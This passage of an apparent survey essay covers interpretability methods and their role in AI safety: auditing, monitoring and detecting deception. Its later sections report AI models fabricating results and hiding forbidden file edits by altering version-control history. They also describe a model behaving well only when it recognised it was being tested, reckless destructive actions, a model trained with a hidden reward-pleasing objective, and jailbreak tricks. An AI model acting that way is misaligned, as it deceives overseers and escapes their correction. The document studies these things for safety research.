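This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the passages that the activations came from. The pair then explained 30–40% of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

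The researchers also tried the carrot couplet on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in that text, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it shows that the text captured something that influenced the output.

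The verbaliser's explanations often contain false details. For example, an explanation of an activation from a passage about Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the input text, because there is no comparable reference for claims about what the model was inferring or planning. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could add inferences of its own.

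For this reason, the researchers used the texts to suggest hypotheses, which they tested in other ways. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code execution tool on a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and the final answer depended more on them than on the tool's result.

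The method's use is also limited by the compute it needs. Training an autoencoder of this kind for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. Explaining each activation then takes about 500 tokens of text, so the researchers considered it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Running a probe or a sparse autoencoder on that scale takes much less compute.

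### Complete explanations and useful ones

The most complete explanations are still of small networks. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could write down the formula that the network uses and test it on every possible input. For a large language model, researchers usually explain one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result does not extend beyond those prompts. They describe choosing a circuit as a trade-off between size and performance, and consider recovering 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. That is reasonable for understanding the main mechanism, but less reassuring for ruling out a rare failure, which could depend on the missing 20%.

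Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that the team had shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading their outputs a less reliable way to monitor them. The team now focuses on monitoring activations directly and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

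The change also affects which units researchers study. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies individual neurons, which need no auxiliary network or labelled data. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can therefore be useful for detection and steering without being completely explained.

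### Automation

Language models now do much of the reading that researchers once did themselves. They label features, write candidate rules for individual weights, and grade the output of other tools. Researchers can check a sample of this work. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a text indicated that Claude had recognised a test, two of them also graded 186 of the texts and agreed with the model's judgements 97% of the time.

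Agents also choose what to investigate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes tests done before release, includes a largely automated review of the model's internals. Monitoring software first flagged worrying transcripts. A Claude-based investigator then read them using a natural language autoencoder, looking for places where the activations seemed to differ from what the model had written or done. Claude sorted the findings into groups, which people then reviewed.

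In one transcript, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second of its two strategies had won decisively in its runs, although the model had no tool for running code. At the tokens where the model reported these results, the autoencoder's text described them as invented. A reader could tell from the transcript alone that the results were fabricated, but the autoencoder's text added evidence that the model represented them as false when it wrote them.

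This arrangement lets a small team examine far more transcripts than it could read, but versions of Claude write the explanations, search them and sort the results. If these versions share a blind spot, the team may never see the cases they miss. Anthropic found one small bias of this sort in a separate test, where Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour about 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had produced them.

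## Does the classification sort every method?

Sorting methods by when they are applied works best for methods used once, on one model. Fitting a probe to a finished model, for example, is clearly post-hoc work. But some projects need work both during and after training, and others connect two models with different histories. How these projects are classified depends on which part one looks at.

### Sparse models still need analysis

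Weight-sparse transformers count as intrinsic because the limit on their weights acts during training, but Gao and colleagues had to prune and patch the trained models to learn how they close strings and lists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. Sparse training makes the first step easier, but researchers still have to do the other two.

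Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied shows how much work can remain. In Python, a program adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`, so a model has to track each variable's type. If an earlier line was `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When the name comes up again, a second head uses it to find that position and copies the type forward. The parts of these heads that the circuit uses have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit might be hard to understand without examples chosen for the task.

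The sparse model also need not be the one a researcher wants to understand. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of maps called a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. If $h$ stands for the dense model's activations and $s$ for the sparse model's, the maps have roughly the form

$$s \approx \text{TopK}(E\,h), \qquad h \approx D\,s$$

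where TopK keeps only the largest entries, as it does in weight-sparse training. Training teaches each map to predict the other model's activations. It also runs hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and penalises them when their output differs from the dense model's.

Because $D$ is linear, a change $\delta$ in the sparse model's activations corresponds to a change $D\delta$ in the dense model's. The researchers used this to test the bridge on quotation marks. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark and chose a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of mark. They calculated the change that would make the channel's activation match the one for a single mark, and added the corresponding change to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was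 weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

This experiment is intrinsic for the sparse model and post-hoc for the dense one, whose weights never change. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Unlike ordinary autoencoder features, these come with a small network that computes each layer's features from those of the previous layer. Two successful edits are only modest evidence that the dense model computes them in the same way.

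### Making attention sparse after training

Developers can also make a model sparse once it has already been trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. In an ordinary attention head, the proportions are never exactly zero, so each token takes at least a little information from every earlier one. The researchers put a gate on each pair of positions. It opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ is the query at one position and $k_j$ the key at another, and blocks the connection completely when closed. Fine-tuning then solves

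$$\min \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates across all layers, $L$ is the ordinary loss, and $\tau$ is a limit close to the original model's loss. If the query and key have a product of −6, the gate opens about once in 400 times. The procedure gradually puts more emphasis on closing gates while the loss is below the limit, and more on prediction when the loss is above it.

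In GPT-2, 0.22% of attention connections stayed active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters, 0.44% stayed active and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. OLMo is far larger than any model made interpretable through weight sparsity, although the weights and the MLP layers stay dense.

Draye and colleagues then analysed the sparse models with standard post-hoc tools. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, patching showed that 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. They also trained transcoders on both versions and traced how each completed the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse version, five heads carried most of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

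The title calls the result "intrinsically interpretable", and Barez and colleagues also list the method among those that build interpretability into a model, though they say its main limitation is that it needs a model that is already trained. That class seems right, since the method changes the model to make it easier to understand. But "during training" could refer to either the original training or the fine-tuning, and knowing when the method is applied doesn't settle which model the explanation is about. The researchers used an extra loss term to keep the sparse model's predictions close to the original's, but two models can make the same predictions in different ways. A circuit with five heads that explains the fine-tuned model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original.

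### Post-hoc findings that guide training

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are useful at several different times. Each is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An automated procedure starts from a description of the trait in words, collects activations from responses that do and don't show it, and subtracts one average from the other:

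$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can suppress the trait in a finished model by subtracting a multiple of $v$ from its activations. They can do this even when fine-tuning introduced the trait by accident.

The same vector can also help before and during fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, measuring the training data along $v$ identifies datasets and individual examples that would induce the trait. During fine-tuning, movement along $v$ correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality, so developers can use it for monitoring. They can also limit how far the model acquires the unwanted trait by adding the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning. If the added vector already supplies the trait, the data put less pressure on the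 weights to produce it. The developers stop adding the vector when fine-tuning ends.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another technique from 2025, removes an unwanted direction instead. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

while the model trains. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The model then has to fit the data without using that direction.

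Neither technique fits neatly into any of the three classes. Researchers find the directions post hoc and apply them in training, but they aim to produce a better-behaved model, which may be no easier to understand. Training against an internal measurement can also make that measurement less reliable, because a model may learn to change the measurement without changing the behaviour it was meant to track.

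Gradient routing is harder to classify. It limits which weights can learn from data on a chosen topic, so that knowledge of the topic ends up in a known part of the network, which developers can later switch off. Sharkey and colleagues discuss it as a form of intrinsic interpretability. It does show researchers where the model stores this knowledge, but the location alone does not show how the model uses it.

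### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Model diffing looks for features or circuits that differ between two models, often the same model before and after fine-tuning. Both models are finished, so the analysis is post-hoc, but the aim is to learn what changed during the training between them. Barez and colleagues say that diffing two checkpoints is a special case of following a model through training. Researchers also diff models with different architectures, and that comparison may not be about development.

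One tool for this is a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that represents both models' activations with a single shared list of features. Suppose a feature for confessing to past mistakes is active in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. Fine-tuning may have created the feature, or it may have changed the direction of one the original already had, and dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish the two cases. The penalty that keeps features sparse can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Even if the feature is new, the researcher has to intervene on it to find out whether the model uses it.

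The data are a further complication. If the fine-tuning text is mostly about medicine, a new medical feature might reflect a change in the text rather than in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure that separates the two. Starting from an autoencoder trained on the original model, researchers train it further on three combinations in turn:

1. the original model with the fine-tuning text,
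2. the fine-tuned model with the original text,
3. the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text.

Features that appear only in the third step probably came from fine-tuning. This makes the comparison fairer, but two snapshots still cannot show when a feature formed or whether the model used a different mechanism between them.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a model behave as it does. Barez and colleagues don't generally count it as mechanistic, because it can connect data to outputs without describing what happens inside the model. Bereska and Gavves nevertheless list a study of influence functions, one of the main attribution techniques, as an example of a post-hoc method. Other attribution techniques would fall at different points on a timeline.

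| Technique | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | The finished weights and the training data |
| TracIn | Checkpoints saved during training |
| Datamodels | Many models retrained on random subsets of the data |

An influence function estimates how the weights would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more. If its loss gets an extra weight of $\varepsilon$, the best weights $\theta^*$ shift at the rate

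$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the slope of the loss on that example and $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Take a model with one weight and two training examples, whose losses are $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$, where the curvature is 1 and the slope for the second example is −1. Increasing that example's weight by 0.1 should therefore move $\theta$ to about 2.1. Retraining would give 2.09. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example.

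TracIn follows the training run instead. At each saved checkpoint $t$, it compares the slopes for a training example and a test example, multiplies by the step size $\eta_t$ and adds up the results:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L_t(\text{test})^\top\,\nabla L_t(\text{train})$$

Suppose a model has one weight and the step size is 0.1. If the slopes of the training example's loss and the test loss are 2 and 3 at an early checkpoint, the contribution is 0.6, so a step on the training example would lower the test loss by about that much. If the slopes later become −1 and 3, the contribution is −0.3. The separate terms show that the example helped early and did harm later, which can't be seen from their total of 0.3.

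Datamodels provide more direct evidence. Researchers retrain a model many times on random subsets of its training data, then fit a regression that predicts the model's output from which examples each subset included. This takes far too much computing power for a large language model.

These techniques estimate slightly different things. The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which may not be true of a large model. A modified version avoids this assumption, but it estimates how the finished weights would shift if one example counted more while the model's predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values. This measures the finished model's sensitivity to the example, which could differ from the example's effect during training. TracIn uses the actual training history, but only at saved checkpoints.

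Some newer work brings attribution closer to mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues mention a technique by Kowal and colleagues that traces internal concepts, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, back to training examples. The technique describes the model's structure post hoc and also investigates where that structure came from.

### Other ways to classify the field

Timing is most useful for identifying what access a method requires. Intrinsic methods need control over training, developmental ones usually need checkpoints, and most post-hoc ones need only finished weights. Timing is much less useful for distinguishing post-hoc methods from one another. Bereska and Gavves treat it as one of four dimensions, alongside whether a method intervenes, how much of the network it covers and how complete an explanation it gives. Ten of the eleven kinds of method in their table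 are post-hoc. Six of those only observe the model and four intervene on it, and this difference matters more than timing for judging a causal claim.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field according to where an explanation's concepts come from. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into parts and then work out what each part does. In concept-based work, they begin with a concept, such as a sentence being true, and look for the part of the network that represents it. Both can happen during or after training:

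| | Reverse engineering | Concept-based work |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Weight-sparse transformers | Concept bottlenecks |
| After training | Sparse autoencoders | Probes |

This separates two intrinsic approaches with different weaknesses. A concept bottleneck has labels only for the concepts its developers thought to include, while a weight-sparse model may contain parts that nobody can interpret. The boundary is imperfect, because Sharkey and colleagues note that circuit research begins with a task that people have defined, which makes its first step concept-based even when the rest is reverse engineering.

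The survey by Barez and colleagues instead sorts research programmes into six orientations:

| Orientation | Main aim |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make progress on specific safety problems without requiring full understanding |
| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely |
| Developmental | Explain how a model's internal structure forms |
| Across time | Predict and influence what a model will become |
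| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves accurately |
| Automated | Analyse far more than people could by hand |

Two of these programmes study training, and they may use the same checkpoints. Developmental interpretability succeeds if its measurements match the formation of real mechanisms, for example if the local learning coefficient changes when induction heads appear. Interpretability across time succeeds if it forecasts behaviour correctly or changes the outcome. Using a persona vector to reject harmful training data would fit interpretability across time, even if nobody learned how the trait develops.

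The six orientations are most useful for understanding a project's goals and how to judge it. They are less useful for sorting methods, and Barez and colleagues say one method can serve several orientations. For example, a simple probe that gives early warning of a problem during training belongs to both the pragmatic and across-time orientations. Intrinsic methods have no row of their own. The survey places them between the ambitious and pragmatic programmes, and suggests they may for now form a separate "Engineering" orientation.

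*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, September 2026) also proposes sorting by time, but according to whether an explanation is available before, during or after inference (running a model on an input). A small decision tree is readable before it receives any input. A concept bottleneck produces readable values as it runs. Post-hoc tools, in this scheme, reconstruct an explanation after the run is complete.

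This scheme is best for deciding whether someone can check a computation before it has consequences. In Yang's example, a customer-service system calculates a refund, and the company can inspect and correct the amount before the system pays it. Yang wants models to have several readable steps like this, and changing any of them should affect the output. The meanings of these steps must also be part of the model, so that people don't need a separate tool to recover them. By that standard, Steerling-8B's named concepts would qualify as readable during inference, but the neurons of a weight-sparse transformer probably would not, because researchers have to work out what they mean.

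The classification is weakest in its last category. Yang places probes among the tools that explain a model only after inference, but a probe can read an activation as soon as the model computes it. A developer can fit a probe months after training ends and still use it to stop a harmful answer before the user sees any of it.

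## What does each class contribute to safety?

Safety researchers want interpretability to do several things, such as stopping a harmful answer before the user sees it. Their main goals differ in when a tool has to work and what it has to find.

| Goal | When | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Before or during training | The model never learns a dangerous mechanism |
| Early warning | During training | Developers notice the mechanism forming before it affects behaviour |
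| Auditing | Before release | Investigators find a hidden problem in the finished model |
| Monitoring | During use | A tool flags a harmful or deceptive answer as the model produces it |
| Correction | Whenever someone finds a problem | Developers remove the cause without damaging other abilities |

Bereska and Gavves suggested in 2024 that interpretability could provide a safety check at every stage. Developers would design models deliberately before training, look for early signs of misalignment (pursuing goals the developers did not intend) during training, and examine the finished model for honesty and deception. So far, researchers have demonstrated more with post-hoc tools, which analyse finished models, than with the other two classes, partly because these tools work on models that companies already sell.

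### Smaller circuits and editable concepts

Intrinsic methods are meant to leave less for an investigator to search through. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao compares his team's sparse circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,600 channels in total, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

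Concept layers let people steer a model. In Steerling-8B, a user who turns a concept down can calculate exactly how much each token's score will change. The best evidence that people can use such controls to correct mistakes comes from a much smaller system. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a concept bottleneck that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. When medical experts corrected the concepts it had predicted, its performance improved significantly. However, experts had to choose those concepts, and a list that suits one task often doesn't suit another.

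A dangerous strategy might not correspond to any named concept. In Steerling-8B, it could then be spread over the unnamed concepts and the residual, where no label would identify it.

Sparse weights and named concepts make a harmful mechanism easier to find or adjust, but they do not stop a model from learning one. The evidence for intrinsic methods therefore concerns auditing and correction more than prevention.

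The tested models are also small. A trillion-parameter model would be 125 times as large as Steerling-8B and would have tens of thousands of times as many nonzero weights as the largest sparse models that researchers have kept interpretable. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models. Their doubt still seems justified for weight sparsity, but later scaling experiments by Guide Labs are some evidence against it for concept layers, since the performance loss did not grow with compute.

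### Predicting and changing the course of training

Biderman and colleagues give the most developed argument for studying training itself. They criticise the habit of fixing a model's problems after training, which they call "fix it in post", after the film industry's practice of leaving problems on set for the editors. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model's bias. Safety fine-tuning can be similarly superficial. Users have got round it by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken it.

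They propose that a science of training should give developers three abilities, each harder than the one before:

1. predicting a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it starts,
2. intervening when a run is heading somewhere undesirable,
3. designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property.

Developers can already use scaling laws to predict a model's final loss well from its size and the available compute. Companies use these forecasts to plan training runs and notice when one is going wrong. Biderman and colleagues want similar forecasts for bias, robustness and dangerous behaviour.

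Memorisation is a useful test case because a model that memorises private text may later reveal it. In earlier work, some of the same researchers tried to predict what a large model would memorise by the end of training. Their predictions were more accurate when based on the model's own partly trained checkpoints than on smaller, fully trained models, but still not good enough to identify which passages it would memorise. The problem remains open.

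Better forecasts would let developers intervene. If a checkpoint showed signs that a model was starting to memorise sensitive text, they could change the data before the memory became fixed. Timing could also matter, since models seem to absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training.

Designing a model's behaviour through training is much further off. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportions as official US employment figures. Matching those proportions in the training images doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method does.

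Some researchers count studies of how circuits form among the most promising work so far. They consider most mechanistic interpretability descriptive because it explains what a finished model computes, not why the computation developed. Knowing how a component developed can change how researchers interpret it. Neurons that respond to only one class of image once seemed a good starting point for understanding image classifiers. Later experiments found that these neurons harmed performance, and a further study explained them as leftovers from early training.

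The evidence that tracking a model's development can give early warning is much weaker than hoped. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know what to track, and Hoogland and colleagues worked out what their stages meant only afterwards. A developer looking for the first signs of deception would have no finished example to work back from and no reliable way to tell which internal change was dangerous.

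Some companies want to use interpretability to guide training directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls this "intentional design" and describes it as a vision whose underlying science still has to be developed.

### Filtering the training data

The strongest evidence that intervening during training can make a model safer comes from an experiment that needed no interpretability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data would keep that knowledge out of a model. They trained three 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, all with the same architecture and each on 550 billion tokens.

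| Model | Documents removed from main training phase | Documents removed from final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |

The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the ones that seemed harmless.

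The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is not itself dangerous but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

The more important test was whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, because anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could undo earlier safeguards with at most a few hundred fine-tuning steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their training data.

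Circuit breaking is a safeguard that fine-tunes a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. It suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, as long as the model was not altered. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

A likely explanation is that circuit breaking leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can make it accessible again, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning. That supports intervening during training. But O'Brien and colleagues changed the data and measured the answers without identifying the circuits that store or use the missing knowledge. Their results show what caused the difference between the models, but not the mechanism behind it. Biderman and colleagues welcome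 this kind of safeguard but warn that a training recipe can work without anyone understanding why.

Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as might happen if a model could search the web. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods worked well together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering also depends on knowing which documents to remove. A keyword list can find articles about viruses, but it is much less obvious which documents would teach a model to deceive its developers.

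### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

Researchers can't easily test an audit on a naturally deceptive model, because they would already need to know about the deception. They therefore train models to have a known flaw and call them model organisms, after the animals biologists use to study disease.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then had teams of researchers who didn't know the objective try to discover it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques the teams could use, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting which features were active. Smith and colleagues consider this a good test of interpretability because it measures whether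 investigators can discover something true about a model that they didn't already know.

The result shows that internal evidence can contribute to a successful audit, but not how often an audit would find a flaw that arose by accident. The way researchers create a model organism may make its flaw unusually easy to find, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave a strong trace in the activations, even on unrelated text.

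Szablewski and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, with nearly all of them within six percentage points of the model used for comparison.

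Most of the methods added the quirk to a finished model, as earlier studies had done. For the most realistic method, the researchers rewrote part of the data for a normal training stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained 96 more models by distillation, which means training a "student" on the outputs of a "teacher" that already has the quirk.

They then tried to discover the quirks with activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering. In the oracle tests, a language model that had not been told the quirk tried to identify it using only the oracles' answers about activations from unrelated prompts. It succeeded in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models but only 16.3% for the students. The success rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers.

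The realistic method also produced models that were among the hardest for the oracles and steering. No other training method was consistently easy or hard, and rankings could change with the quirk, the tool or the original model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk better, made the oracles less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made them more accurate in two, and hardly changed their accuracy in the other four.

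This is a serious problem for measuring progress in auditing, because a tool could do well on a benchmark due to how the benchmark's models were trained. Most of the best results also came from comparing a model with its version from before the quirk was added, and investigators may not have a suitable earlier version of a commercial model.

The models were small and their quirks harmless, so the percentages may not carry over to deception in a frontier model. The researchers expect flaws acquired earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they changed only one late stage. Still, their results give post-hoc auditors a reason to care about training history, because the same tool can reveal very different things about two models that behave alike.

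### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which report the tests it runs on a model before release, increasingly include evidence from inside the model. The clearest practical benefit so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. According to Smith and colleagues, this result was misleading, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

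The researchers obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They only partly understood how the model recognised tests. Subtracting a direction might also cause bad behaviour by disturbing the model in some other way. The 8% is therefore better as evidence that the original 0% was unreliable than as an estimate of how the model would behave in use.

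Natural language autoencoders have since revealed signs of evaluation awareness that the model did not express. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that their explanations mentioned a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure was below 1% on conversations from real users who had agreed to share them. This contrast is reassuring because a tool with a general tendency to mention tests would probably have done so in both settings.

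In April 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to the newsletter *Agentic AI*, early versions occasionally did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control system to keep the edits out of the history. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions.

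Anthropic also looked at the model's internals during these incidents. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find features that affected its output. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

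The altered file history was already good evidence of concealment. The features count against innocent explanations, such as the model tidying up the history without considering who would see it. But a feature for concealment might also activate when a model considers how its actions could look to others, so the feature's label alone cannot show that the model intended to deceive.

Internal evidence can also help developers choose a remedy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if a model deletes a file because it doesn't know that it shouldn't, but they are less likely to help if the model represents the action as forbidden and does it anyway.

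A model's outputs sometimes reveal its awareness of being tested without special tools. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's outputs mentioned being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. Mythos 5's outputs did not always mention this awareness, and internal measurements are most useful in such cases.

The overall judgement of risk still depends heavily on behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Interpretability tools may help explain such incidents, but the behaviour itself prompted the company to change its assessment.

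### Comparison with behavioural testing

Behavioural tests measure what people ultimately care about, work without access to the weights, and don't depend on whether a researcher has labelled a feature correctly. But a score doesn't always show how a model obtained it. On the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, choosing the longest of four answers gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could guess without reading them, because otherwise a filtered model might have appeared to know biology it had never learned.

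Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could improve on such tests by finding the cause of a known failure, detecting a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer, and predicting failures that nobody has seen. Their example of a faulty mechanism comes from tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some models could answer correctly after reading only one of the sentences. Researchers eventually discovered this shortcut by trying many carefully chosen inputs. An internal method might have revealed it without anyone guessing what to test.

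Lee and colleagues are much less confident that current tools can do this. Steering along a feature may change the behaviour on one input but fail on a similar-looking one. In one study, a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from chats found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. Several features can also seem to explain the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to include falsifiable predictions, including some about unfamiliar inputs.

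The disagreement is sharpest over deception. A deceptive model could give its developers whatever answers they hoped for, but it seems much less able to fake its internal computations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might also make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

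In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) rejected his earlier view that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards. In his view, supporters of this idea were rightly strict about the flaws of behavioural tests but not about those of interpretability. Superposition, errors in the tools and the difficulty of understanding a whole model limit what researchers can conclude, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that deception is absent is especially hard, because researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place.

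Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. A commenter pointed out that some probes had already detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes exceeded 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

Even 99% accuracy would not be enough for some uses. Suppose 10 in every million interactions are deceptive, which is the upper limit Anthropic gave for the rate of concealment incidents in Mythos Preview. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 10 correct ones. It could still help choose which conversations to examine, but a single alarm would be weak evidence against the model.

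Nanda's alternative was to use interpretability as one of several safeguards. Its value then depends partly on whether it makes different mistakes from the others. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal audit misses 30%, together they would miss 6% if their mistakes were independent. If the audit missed every deceptive model that the behavioural tests missed, together they would still miss 20%.

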